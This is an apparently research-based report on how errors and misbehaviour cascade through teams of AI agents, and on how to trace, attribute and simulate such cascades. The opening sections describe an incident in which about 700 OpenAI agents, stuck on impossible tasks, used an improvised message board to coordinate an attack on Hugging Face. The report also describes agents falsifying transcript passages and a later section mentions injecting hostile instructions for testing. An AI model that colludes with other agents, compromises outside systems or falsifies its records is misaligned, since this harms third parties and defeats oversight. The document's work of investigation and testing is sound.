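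Clearing the store had removed the messages but had not changed the model. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels in rare cases, and the research model had been in training while the earlier board existed. A habit could therefore pass from the May agents to July agents that had never read their messages. A communication graph does not show this route, because it runs through the model's training. Nearly all the July agents ran on that model, so its training was a common cause among them.

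Old files provided a more direct route. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found and used material that earlier agents had left in the store. METR also saw signs that a later group had rediscovered the board and adopted its method of signing messages. If the lamp company deletes its agents' shared notes after a bad order, it should also check what the agents saved elsewhere and whether anyone has used those runs for training.

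### Did the agents make each other worse?

The agents on the board may have made each other worse, or agents already inclined to cheat may have found each other there. The agents probably didn't differ in character, because almost all of them were copies of the same model. They differed mainly in their tasks and in how long they could work.

Those differences explain much of who joined the board. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Relative to their numbers, they came up about 47 times as often as the others (0.93/0.22 divided by 0.07/0.78). OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part, and that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident. Many agents had started looking for ways to cheat before they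 found other agents to cheat with.

What happened on the board is harder to explain this way. An agent that only wanted to pass its own task had no reason to ruin its chances for the others, but some did. One agent with a very large remaining budget worried that ending its run for an experiment would forfeit its chance of success, but it agreed after others urged it to go ahead. METR couldn't determine how that experiment ended, but it found several cases in which agents crashed or ended their own runs while sending useful information to the board. Training may have made the agents willing to help their peers, but they could only act on that willingness in a group.

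The jump in participation on 11 July is more ambiguous. The posts that set it off encouraged agents but also gave them a method that worked. An isolated agent might have attacked Hugging Face just as readily if it had known the method.

To separate the effect of persuasion from that of opportunity, researchers could give a copy of the research model the same impossible task, a mock version of Hugging Face and the working method, but no messages from peers. METR couldn't try this because OpenAI had deactivated the model and restricted access to it. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's products. This is a reason not to apply the 90% figure to ordinary deployments, but the experiments didn't isolate the influence of peers.

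OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. The evidence supports this, since agents that were stuck and already willing to cheat found the board and used it to combine many separate attempts into a joint attack. Harmful beliefs had spread less easily than harmless ones in laboratory tests, but the agents in those tests didn't have an impossible task that a harmful belief seemed to help with.

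### Reconstructing the incident

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that, before METR published its count, people believed one or two agents had carried out the attack. METR also revised its own view as it received more data. It first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, mostly by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a random sample of messages, it then found 15 about the attack, but could trace only three of them to agents in the transcripts.

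OpenAI then provided a broader set, chosen by a simple search for agents that used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them and another six to a likely source. It concluded that the set covered well over 95% of the relevant agents' activity on the board, apart from a small amount missing from individual transcripts.

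The board's records had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and they didn't give the time of each action. METR estimated the times by finding moments when an agent had happened to learn the time, then spacing the steps between those moments evenly. It needed these estimates to match messages with the agents that wrote and read them, and to work out which agents could have learnt something from which others.

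Three people couldn't read all this in six days, so they used roughly $400,000 in computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident, so the investigation had the weakness that Anderson warns about in monitors that share a model with the agents they watch. METR didn't catch Sol lying but couldn't rule it out. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, also contained passages that agents had falsified, although all the cases METR found were small tests.

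### From one incident to a rate

The OpenAI incident shows that agents can draw each other into harmful behaviour outside an experiment designed to cause it. The AI Village, a longer-running public example, involved a more ordinary error in which several agents spent days looking for a contact list that did not exist. In both cases, agents influenced each other partly through stored files.

Neither case shows how often this happens. To estimate a rate, you would need to know how many other runs let agents reach each other and ended without trouble, but such runs rarely get a public investigation. METR's transcripts came from agents that had used the board, so they can't show how the agents that never found it behaved.

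The 90% participation rate describes a single event rather than many separate observations, because the 700 attackers shared a board and a target and nearly all ran on one model. The rate might have been much lower if the agent that reported the first success had run out of time a day earlier.

There is better evidence that agents will build a communication channel if they can. They did so in May and twice on 8 July, when the agents involved apparently acted independently. METR adds that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

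Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR doesn't know. All of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by then or stopped soon afterwards, and activity fell sharply. This resembles an accidental test of what happens when a network loses its hubs, but so many ordinary agents also stopped that nobody can tell how much the loss of the coordinators mattered.

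The Decoder reports that METR recommends ablation tests to find out where such behaviour comes from. In these tests, researchers remove specific parts of a model's training data to see how its behaviour changes. Such a test could show whether the July agents would still have built a message board if the model hadn't learnt from the runs in May.

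## What it takes to draw a cascade

To draw how 400 lamps became 4,000, the lamp company needs the messages its agents sent each other. It also needs to know what information each agent had, what each agent did with its tools, and what happened outside the system as a result.

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted, with its model and instructions | Two copies of the ordering agent look like one |
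| Times from synchronised clocks | An order can seem to come before the forecast it relied on |
| Every message, word for word | Nobody can see where 400 turned into 4,000 |
| The full context each agent had when it wrote | A warning that the ordering agent never saw looks like one it ignored |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | A failed database lookup looks like an invented number |
| Changes to memory and shared files | A note from last spring affects an order but has no visible source |
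| Effects outside the system | The drawing stops at an approved invoice, and nobody knows whether the money left the bank |

The context is the easiest of these to overlook. Software often shortens or summarises old messages before a model reads them, so a log can show that a message was sent even though the recipient never saw it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such information matters. (This is a different Chen from the one who planted faults in arithmetic chains.) They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, saving every request to a language model and every reply. They then asked a language model which agent and which step had caused each failure. With the full record, it named the right agent 62% of the time and the right step 28% of the time. These figures fell to 54% and 18% when the agents' inputs were hidden, and to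 51% and 16% when the description of the system was hidden too.

The collection, called TraceElephant, numbers each step but doesn't give clock times. Step numbers are enough when agents take turns. If the lamp company's agents work in parallel on different servers, the company needs clock times too, or it will have to estimate them afterwards, as METR did for OpenAI's agents.

### Three drawings of one order

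Suppose the sales records correctly show 400 lamps, but the forecasting agent adds a zero. The trace contains six events in this order: (1) the forecasting agent reads the records; (2) it writes a forecast of 4,000; (3) the payment agent pays an unrelated electricity bill; (4) the ordering agent reads both the forecast and the records, then orders 4,000 lamps; (5) the supplier sends an invoice; and (6) the payment agent checks the invoice against the order and pays it.

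In a drawing of a cascade, each event is a node, and the meaning of the arrows determines which events they join. If arrows show time order, they join each event to the next. If they show information flow, they join two events when whoever carried out the later one had information from the earlier one. If they show cause, they join two events when correcting the earlier one would have corrected the later one.

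| Link | By time | By information flow | By cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records → forecast | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forecast → electricity bill | Yes | No | No |
| Electricity bill → order | Yes | No | No |
| Sales records → order | No | Yes | No |
| Forecast → order | No | Yes | Yes |
| Order → invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invoice → payment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order → payment | No | Yes | Yes |

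The drawing by time leaves out the most important link, from the forecast to the order, because an electricity bill happened to come between them. The drawing by information flow includes that link but has an identical arrow from the sales records, so the arrows alone don't show that the ordering agent had the right number and used the wrong one. Only the drawing by cause starts at the forecast, where the mistake was made.

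If a clerk had typed 4,000 into the records instead, the first two drawings would look the same, but the drawing by cause would start at the records. It could also be harder to work out, because the ordering agent might order 4,000 lamps based on either the forecast or the records alone. Correcting only the forecast, or only the ordering agent's copy of the records, would then change nothing. A tester who changed one thing at a time would conclude that neither source mattered. Finding causal links therefore requires counterfactual runs, sometimes with several changes at once, while a good trace is enough for the other two drawings.

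*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the difference between how information flows and how an error spreads. A team of agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a ranking from the web. At step 16, another compared it with the second ranking but left out *Demon Slayer*, so at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. Information flowed from step 12 to 16 to 19, but the ranking retrieved at step 12 was correct, so the error began at step 16.

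A cascade can also start from a fault that existed before the run. *TRACE* (2026) describes a planted fault in which an outdated instruction file sends invoices under $50,000 through the ordinary payment route, although the current policy sets the limit at $25,000. An invoice for $45,000 takes the wrong route, and later steps ignore two flags marking it for procurement's approval. A trace of only the agents' messages would have no node for the outdated file.

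### Recognising the same claim

A message usually contains several claims, and perhaps only one is false. Someone drawing the path of that claim has to decide when two sentences mean the same thing. If the false claim is a figure of 4,000 units, a search for "4,000" would miss "four thousand units" and "ten times last month's sales", and would wrongly include an invoice for $4,000.

A better method is natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether one statement supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. Xie and colleagues tested several models on statements from their agents' logs, plus some added paraphrases and contradictions. The best model, a large version of DeBERTa, labelled 82.7% correctly, compared with 11.5% for a simple measure of word overlap. GPT-4o-mini labelled 78.8% correctly, but most of the statements it labelled as supported were not.

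The main experiments used a smaller DeBERTa model, which rarely made that mistake. However, the published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 52 statements, eight of them truly supported, of which the small model identified four. Missing that many may be acceptable in a filter, where the main danger is letting a false claim through, but a drawing would lack about half the links between a claim and its restatements.

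Silent reliance is even harder to detect. An ordering agent may write "book a second warehouse" only because it read a forecast of 4,000 lamps, but the sentence neither supports nor contradicts the forecast, so comparing the two can't reveal the link. A person or a model could read the agent's whole context and judge whether the decision would make sense without the forecast, but they would be making an educated guess about a run that never took place.

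### How a lineage graph follows a claim

The claim-checking program of Xie and colleagues stores its results in a "lineage graph". Suppose the forecasting agent writes, "We sold 410 lamps last month. We will sell 4,000 next month. The supplier needs our order by Friday." A language model splits the message into three atomic claims, each small enough to check separately. Each claim becomes a node labelled with its source and time, and links show which claims support or contradict each other.

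If the program has already confirmed the sales records, it marks the claim about last month green and confirms it too. It marks the forecast yellow because past sales of 410 neither support nor strictly contradict future sales of 4,000. The Friday deadline is also yellow. A claim that 4,000 lamps were sold last month would be red.

A yellow claim stays in the graph as unverified unless the program looks it up and settles it. Until then, the program won't use it as evidence for other claims. If the clerk's wrong figure were among the confirmed claims, the program would mark the true figure red.

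The program can also replay old logs, including those of teams that never used it. It splits and compares the messages as before, but blocks nothing. Xie and colleagues suggest that auditors could use the result to identify which agent introduced a false claim, trace the claim from agent to agent, and estimate the error coverage S(t) in each round. They measured how well the program blocks errors in live teams, but not how accurately it reconstructs cascades from old logs.

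The program would probably need some changes for that purpose. As described, it compares claims only with confirmed ones, which suits a filter, but a false forecast will often be unverified. To draw the forecast's path, the program would have to link each restatement to the earlier unverified claim and check that the second agent had read the first one's message. OpenAI's agents invented personal mailboxes at least twice without copying each other, and a graph based on similar wording alone would have shown an arrow between the inventors.

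### Software that draws agents' runs

Two tools from the company Holistic AI and University College London turn traces into interactive graphs. *AgentSeer* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that shows two linked graphs side by side. In the action graph, each node is something a language model did, such as writing a reply, calling a tool or contacting another agent, and the nodes are in chronological order. The component graph shows the agents, their tools, and their short-term and long-term memory. Clicking an action opens its full input and output and highlights the components involved.

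The demonstration of AgentSeer uses a team of six agents that analyses sales for an online shop. A main agent deals with the shop's owner, a second manages the final report, and four specialists analyse revenue, orders, products and strategy. A tester can use the tool to attach a hostile instruction to any action in the trace and run that action again, to look for weak points in the middle of a job.

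AgentSeer builds its graphs with fixed rules, so the same trace always gives the same drawing. *AgentGraph*, by Wu, Cho and colleagues, has a language model read the trace and extract the graph. It allows six kinds of node (agents, tasks, tools, inputs, outputs and humans) and a fixed set of links, such as "uses" from an agent to a tool and "produces" from a task to an output. For a long trace, the model reads overlapping sections separately, and the software merges the results.

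A language model can recognise a task that no rule would find in the log, but it can also invent one. AgentGraph therefore connects every node and link to numbered lines in the trace, which a user can open and check. This makes invented events easier to catch than invented relationships. For example, the lines may show that the forecast and the order both contain 4,000, but they can't show that the ordering agent got the number from the forecast.

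For the lamp company, AgentSeer's separate memory nodes would be useful if an old note had influenced the order. AgentGraph has no memory node, so a shared file would have to appear as an input or an output. Its listed links connect outputs to people but not to other agents, so the forecast would appear both as the forecasting agent's output and as the ordering agent's input. AgentGraph's task nodes would, however, make it easier to see what each agent was supposed to do. Neither tool gives each claim its own node, so a user would still have to open the messages to find the wrong number. The papers are short demonstrations and don't measure how often the drawings are right.

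Agentology looks similar, but its purpose is to show how interacting agents might cause large-scale harm. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) created the notation in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*. Its structure diagrams use different symbols for humans, predictable agents and unpredictable agents, and different lines for one-way information, two-way communication, and coordination through a change in the environment. A second type of diagram shows how processes follow each other and feed back into earlier ones.

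Darius and colleagues applied the notation to imagined scenarios, including trading agents that destabilise an electricity market and welfare agents that gradually develop a form of social scoring. An arrow in these diagrams means that one agent could influence another, while an arrow in AgentSeer or AgentGraph should correspond to something in a log. The lamp company could use Agentology before building its purchasing team, for example to spot a feedback loop through a shared folder, but the diagram wouldn't be evidence of how a particular order went wrong.

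### How well programs find the first mistake

Drawing a cascade by cause requires finding where it started. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used test of whether programs can do this. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. For each failure, three experts identified the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The labelling took them 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. In 2025, language models named the right agent in at most 53.5% of failures and the right step in at most 14.2%.

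By October 2026, Deng and colleagues had raised these figures to 72.3% and 52.7%. Their method, DeFA, first has a language model map which steps used information from which others. It then looks for suspicious steps, works out where each error came from and what it affected, and chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have saved the run. Most of the gain in finding the step came from the method rather than newer models, since the same model found only 17.9% of the steps when it read each trace in one go.

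Much higher figures come from planted errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro was built by planting an error in each of a set of successful runs and keeping the 12,326 that then failed. In *RecordRoute* (2026), Duan, Li and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the text versions of these runs. The model compares the steps of a trace by their words and word fragments, then picks the one that looks most like a decisive error.

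| Failed runs | Method | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, natural errors | Zhang and colleagues, best result | 14.2% |
| Who&When, natural errors | Deng and colleagues | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant, natural errors | Duan and colleagues | 27.1% |
| TraceElephant, natural errors | Chen and colleagues, with reruns | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, planted errors | Deng and colleagues, 300 runs | 80.3% |
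| Who&When Pro, planted errors | Duan and colleagues | 90.9% |

The 90.9% result is probably better evidence about planted errors than about cascades. When Duan and colleagues removed the task descriptions and hid the content words, their method still found 86.8% of the planted steps, so it hardly needed the content of the agents' messages. On agent frameworks that weren't in its training data, its accuracy fell to 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% that always guessing the last step would have scored.

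Planted errors can leave clues that natural ones don't. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) found in *BLADE* that in 636 of 811 runs from one framework, the planted step could be identified from a log of the coordinator's instructions, because the altered message no longer matched its entry. They removed this clue before testing their method, but a company buying a diagnostic tool should ask whether the seller did the same.

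Guo and colleagues also tested whether a drawing of information flow helps a model find the decisive error. The drawing alone changed step accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.5 percentage points, depending on the set of runs. They then had a model examine how agents used what they received, for example whether an agent misread a correct source or faithfully passed on someone else's mistake. This raised accuracy by another 2.4 to 3.4 points in all four sets. The gains are modest, but they support distinguishing where information came from and where it went wrong.

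Some of the remaining errors may be disagreements about blame. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the forecast is the decisive error in the lamp order. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if it was supposed to check for such mistakes and didn't. If the ordering agent had been told to check forecasts, it would be the right answer in TraceElephant. A program that named the forecasting agent would get no credit, even though a company would want to know about both mistakes.

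Benchmarks also differ in where the errors are. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early, while *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found that in two sets of longer traces, averaging 29 and 120 steps, they mostly come in the middle or later. A program that has learnt to pick early steps could therefore do well on Who&When and badly on the longer traces.

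Drawing a cascade takes more than finding the first mistake, because a program could name the right first agent and still get most of the path wrong. *CASPIAN* (2026), which deals with attacks on teams of agents, separately scores how well a program identifies the agent where the cascade began, the agent that amplified it, the agent that carried it between parts of the team, and the path it took. One way to score a path is to divide the number of links that the true and drawn paths share by the total number of distinct links in the two paths. If each path has four links and they share three, the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

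For now, these methods are better at narrowing a failure down to a few steps than at identifying the exact one. On 126 natural failures from Who&When, the method of Duan and colleagues ranked the right step first 37.5% of the time and among its top three 77.8% of the time. Reading three steps instead of the whole trace would save a person a lot of work. Imperfect diagnoses can also help agents improve. When Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that writes advice for agents, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual feedback.

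### What a drawing leaves out

If the supplier uses its own sales agent, the lamp company can't see that agent's context or memory, so the company's drawing will have a gap between the order and the invoice. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers couldn't reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone. Two companies could combine their traces after a failure, but they would first have to agree on how to match agents, messages and clocks.

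The companies may also have good reasons to refuse to share their traces. A complete trace contains everything each agent read, which could include customers' addresses, employees' messages and the highest price the buyer would pay. These details may appear many times, because an agent's context often repeats the same text at every step. Removing them makes the trace safer to share but can destroy the evidence. If the supplier blacks out quantities, nobody can see where 400 became 4,000. The companies could instead exchange a digital fingerprint of each message to check that both had the same text without revealing it, but a single changed word would produce a different fingerprint, so a mismatch wouldn't show what had changed.

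Large drawings are hard to read even when the data is complete. If 100 agents all read each other's messages, each round adds 9,900 arrows. The message board that OpenAI's agents used had about 1.2 million entries. Software can hide most of this by summarising parts of the run or showing only one claim. In three sets of runs, Guo and colleagues found the decisive step at least as often by examining 13% to 23% of the possible handoffs as by examining all of them. But a filter can hide a cascade. If the lamp company shows only messages that mention the forecast, it won't see the hundred small purchase orders that wore out the human reviewer.

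A trace records events, so it has no entry for a check that never ran or a question that nobody asked. In the *TRACE* example, the missing approval is visible only because a flag marked it as necessary. The lamp company could compare each trace with a list of required steps and draw the missing ones as empty boxes, but this would still miss any safeguard that nobody had thought to list.

A drawing of one run also cannot show how likely its path was. The arrow from the forecast to the order would look the same whether the ordering agent accepted such forecasts in one run out of a hundred or in ninety-nine.

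## What it takes to simulate a cascade's outcomes

Suppose the lamp company has traced its order for 4,000 lamps back to the forecast and now wants to set aside money for future mistakes. To decide how much, it needs to know how often its agents make such an error, how often the error ends in a payment, and how much each bad payment costs. A simulation can estimate all three, but it needs information that no single trace contains.

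### What goes into a forecast

A forecast needs a model of how each agent responds to its inputs. The most faithful option is to run the actual agents. Reid and colleagues (2025) advise testers to configure them exactly as the company will use them, because rewording an agent's instructions or giving it a new tool effectively creates a different agent. A faster option is to replace each agent with a measured rate, such as "accepts 50% of wrong forecasts", or with a formula such as the β–δ model. The company could then simulate a million orders in seconds, but the rates would apply only to that version of the agents.

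The simulated world also has to react to what the agents do. A real supplier might have only 1,000 lamps in stock, or might phone to ask whether 4,000 is a typing error. A simulated supplier that ships whatever the agent orders will make cascades look more harmful than they are. Testers can build the environment from rules or a predictive model, or have a language model describe what happens next. Reid and colleagues would also include the messaging systems, shared databases, access controls and monitors around the agents, since these can spread a cascade or stop it.

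The company then needs to know how often seed faults occur, which it can work out from its own records by comparing old forecasts with the sales that followed. Forecasting attacks instead requires a model of the attacker, with assumptions about their knowledge, budget and ability to adapt.

The measured harm depends on what happens after the payment. An unwanted order of 3,600 lamps at $20 each costs $72,000, but if the supplier takes back half of such orders, the average loss falls to $36,000. Reid and colleagues work through a very similar case, in which a factory's forecast is ten times too high. They suggest planting the error in a simulation, adding up the unnecessary spending on materials, overtime and shipping, and timing how long a human manager takes to trace the crisis to the wrong figure. A long delay could leave the lamp company unable to return the lamps.

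Finally, the company needs data to calibrate the simulation, which means setting its parameters so that its results match observed data. It needs separate data to validate the simulation, which means checking its results against observations not used for calibration. In *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, Xia, Kuang and Hu (2026) used language models to simulate people's activities during a heatwave. The correlation with real behaviour was 0.35 without observed data and 0.84 with it. This result is encouraging for simulating the company's customers, but it is little evidence about simulating its purchasing agents.

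Reid and colleagues warn that a more complex simulation can look more like a real business in general but be harder to calibrate to any particular one.

### Drawing and simulating compared

| | Drawing a cascade | Simulating its outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How did 400 lamps become 4,000 in this order? | How often will the company pay for a bad order, and what will it lose? |
| Inputs | The trace of one run, and counterfactual runs to establish causes | Fault rates, models of the agents and any attacker, an environment, costs, and data to check them |
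| Output | A graph of events and the links between them | A rate or a range of losses, with its uncertainty |
| Typical error | A missing link, or an arrow between events that didn't affect each other | A precise number for a system that differs from the real one |

A drawing of a real failure may reveal a shared folder that is missing from the simulation, and the simulation produces traces that the company can draw.

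### How many runs a forecast takes

Suppose the forecasting agent gets 2% of its forecasts badly wrong, the ordering agent accepts 50% of those, and the payment agent pays for 40% of the resulting orders. The chance of a bad payment is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.004, or 4 in 1,000 runs.

If the company didn't know these rates, it could run the whole team many times and count the bad payments. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate. If the true rate is p and the company wants a standard error no larger than a fraction r of it, the number of independent runs it needs is

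n = (1 − p) / (p × r²).

A relative standard error of 10% (r = 0.1) requires n = 0.996 / (0.004 × 0.01) = 24,900 runs. About 100 of them would end in a bad payment. Nearly all the others would start with a good forecast, so they wouldn't show how errors spread.

The company can avoid most of this work by starting each run just after a wrong forecast. The chance of a bad payment is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the number of runs needed is n = 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.01) = 400. Multiplying the rate of bad payments in these runs by 2%, the chance of a wrong forecast, gives the overall rate.

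This shortcut requires a good separate estimate of the 2%. If the agent actually gets 3% of forecasts wrong, the answer will be a third too low, however many runs the company does. When both parts are uncertain, the company could keep the overall error at 10% by estimating each to within about 7%, which would take 800 runs and 9,800 past forecasts. Checking old forecasts against sales takes little work, but a small company may not have 9,800 of them.

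Testing each hand-over separately saves even more runs in longer chains. Suppose an error must pass five hand-overs and has a 10% chance at each, so it gets through all five once in 100,000 attempts. Estimating that rate directly to within 10% would take about 10 million runs. Testing each hand-over separately, from a state in which the error has already got that far, would take about 4,500 tests per hand-over, or 22,500 in total. Statisticians call this method multilevel splitting. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) uses a version of it and traces the idea back to 1951.

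Testers can also take starting points from the runs themselves. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a batch of partly written answers, copy those that seem to be heading for a rare event, and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a weight so that the extra copies don't inflate the estimate.

For example, the lamp company could start 100 runs and find two wrong forecasts. It could then continue 50 runs from the two wrong forecasts and 50 from the 98 good ones. Each run continued from a wrong forecast would have a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If ten of them ended in a bad payment, the estimate would be 10 × 0.0004 = 0.004. Liu and colleagues prove that such estimates are right on average, whichever runs the tester copies. A single estimate can still be far off, in this case because all 50 copies come from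 the same two wrong forecasts.

The method was tested on text from single models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses a different method for rare harmful answers, and its extension to several turns (2026) needs a model of how the user responds. For a team of agents, it would also need a model of how each of the other agents responds.

Repeating a large simulation can take a lot of computation, even with these shortcuts. One run of *SocioVerse2* (2026), a simulation of a human society, took about 275,000 model calls for 19,235 agents over 15 steps. Running it 400 times would take about 110 million calls.

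### Why shared causes break the multiplication

Multiplying 50% by 40% is correct if the 40% comes from bad orders that the ordering agent actually placed. It can be wrong if the company tested the payment agent separately, because the same circumstances may lead both agents to accept an error.

Suppose half of all wrong forecasts come during sales promotions, when large orders look normal. The ordering agent accepts 90% of wrong forecasts during promotions and 10% at other times. The payment agent, tested on an equal mix of bad orders from both periods, pays for 70% of those placed during promotions and 10% of the rest. The averages are still 50% and 40%, but the chance that an error gets past both agents is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.32 instead of 0.20, so the company should expect 6.4 bad payments per 1,000 runs instead of 4.

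The second rate is wrong. Most of the bad orders that reach the payment agent come from promotions, and the agent pays for 64% of all the bad orders that reach it. Multiplying 50% by 64% gives the right answer, 32%.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong figures in the work of a team of four agents that wrote financial reports, and put the same automatic number check at each of the three hand-overs. The checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors. If each check missed errors independently of the others, 10.6% would have got past all three, but 23.1% did.

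The later checks mostly caught errors that the first had already caught. Of the errors the first check missed, the other two together caught only about 6%. Singh and Pawar mention differences in how agents wrote numbers, such as rounding and changes of unit, which could defeat the same check more than once. They compare their prediction with a smaller figure, the 16.2% of errors that survived in the final report. But agents often dropped wrong numbers on their own, so only 60.7% of the errors survived even with no checks.

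Shared causes also increase the number of runs a forecast needs. If the company runs its team 100 times on each day's data, an unusual day can affect all 100 runs. With a correlation of only 0.05 between runs from the same day, the company needs 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 times as many runs, which raises the total from 24,900 to about 148,000. Using more days with fewer runs on each would reduce that total.

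### Branching from a saved run

*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system from PayPal that starts runs partway through a task to find weak points. Its risk analyser first guides one run of the task to the end. At each intermediate state that the task requires, it saves the agents, the apps, the messages and the log of actions. It then starts eight unguided runs from each saved state and uses the share that succeed as the baseline.

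Next, it repeats this with a disturbance added. A language model writes eight disturbances for each task, two of each kind in the table below, and the analyser measures how much each one lowers the success rate and how many extra turns it causes. The risk score weights lost successes at 0.7 and delay at 0.3.

| Disturbance | Example for the lamp company | Average share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
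| Changing stored data | The sales records show 4,000 instead of 400 | 12% |
| Inserting a misleading message | A false message cancels the last order | 4% |
| Tampering with a tool's result | The supplier's system reports an error after accepting an order | 38% |
| Disrupting the system | The database times out or saves only half of an order | 46% |

The shares come from five tasks given to a customer-support agent running on GPT-5.2. The worst single disturbance, tampering with a tool's result while the agent was filing a dispute, lowered its success rate by 80 percentage points.

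When the task was to check whether a customer could get a refund, the agent passed all its ordinary tests, but only three of the eight runs from the first saved state succeeded, even without any disturbance. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 69%.

Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as a weakness that ordinary tests hide. But when they reran an equivalent task from the beginning, the agent reached the goal in 43 of 48 attempts. The low figure may therefore result from one unlucky saved state, or from a side effect of restarting there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* lists the same danger among its limitations, since the states a tester prepares may differ from those agents reach in real use. The lamp company could reduce the problem by saving states from many different runs.

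The risk shares are also easy to misread. AgentWorld calculates them with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each kind of disturbance's contribution across all possible combinations. The analyser doesn't run these combinations, but assumes that the effect of several disturbances together is the sum of their separate effects, up to a maximum of 100%. If the separate drops are 30, 20, 10 and 0 points, the shares are 50%, 33%, 17% and 0%. The shares therefore don't reflect any harm that two faults cause only together, such as a mistaken order and a wrong spending limit.

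The shares also don't predict what will cause most failures in practice, because the tester chose how often each disturbance occurred. Suppose the shares reflect how much harm each disturbance does when it happens. If the system is disrupted in one task in 10,000 and a misleading message arrives in one in 100, the messages would cause about nine times as many failures as the disruptions, despite their 4% share.

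AgentWorld also combines its evidence into a "belief" that a saved state is risky, and the refund state scored 0.73. The calculation treats the pieces of evidence as independent, but two of them appear to be the same measured drop in success. Counting that drop once would lower the score to 0.59.

The software can connect agents in several layouts, including a hub and a hierarchy, but this experiment tested one support agent with simulated customers. It therefore measured how that agent coped with faults, not how far the faults spread. To study a cascade, the lamp company would have to save the state of all its agents after the forecast, change the forecast number in some branches, and run each branch through to the payment.

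### Estimates without a full simulation

Some researchers try to estimate the risk of a cascade without running the team of agents repeatedly. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) introduced IE-Prop, which uses the trace of a finished run to estimate each agent's chance of being wrong.

IE-Prop starts with a score, b, based on how uncertain the agent was. For each message the agent received, a trained model then looks at what the sender wrote and what the agent did with it. The model produces two adjustments: d₀, which applies if the sender was right, and d₁, which applies if the sender was wrong. Because nobody knows which is true, IE-Prop mixes them according to the sender's own estimated risk, r. With one sender, the formula is

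risk = σ(b + (1 − r)d₀ + r × d₁),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a score into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the ordering agent's score is −1, which corresponds to a risk of 27%. The forecasting agent's risk is 40%, and the adjustments are −0.5 if the forecast is right and 2 if it is wrong (d₁). The total is −1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 2 = −0.5, so the ordering agent's risk rises to 38%. IE-Prop can also represent correction. If the ordering agent had questioned the forecast, d₁ could be negative and the ordering agent's risk could fall.

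*Before Agents Speak* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates each agent's risk of error before a run begins. Its program, HalluProp, uses only the task, the agents' role descriptions and the communication graph to estimate the chance that each agent makes its own mistake and the chance that a mistake crosses each link. If the ordering agent has a 1% chance of making its own mistake, the forecasting agent has a 2% risk of error, and errors pass from the forecasting agent to the ordering agent half the time, the ordering agent's risk is 1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.02), or about 2%. The formula assumes that these sources of error are independent, so, like the multiplication above, it can be wrong when errors share a cause.

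Both papers report their accuracy as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every wrong answer ranks above every right one.

IE-Prop's AUROC was on average about 0.05 higher than that of a baseline that used the receiving agent's work but not the messages it had received. In teams arranged in a sequence, carrying risk forward from earlier agents raised the average AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655. These modest gains come from teams of four agents running on small Qwen3 models. When Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on a set of questions it hadn't been trained on, its scores ranged from 0.546 to 0.755.

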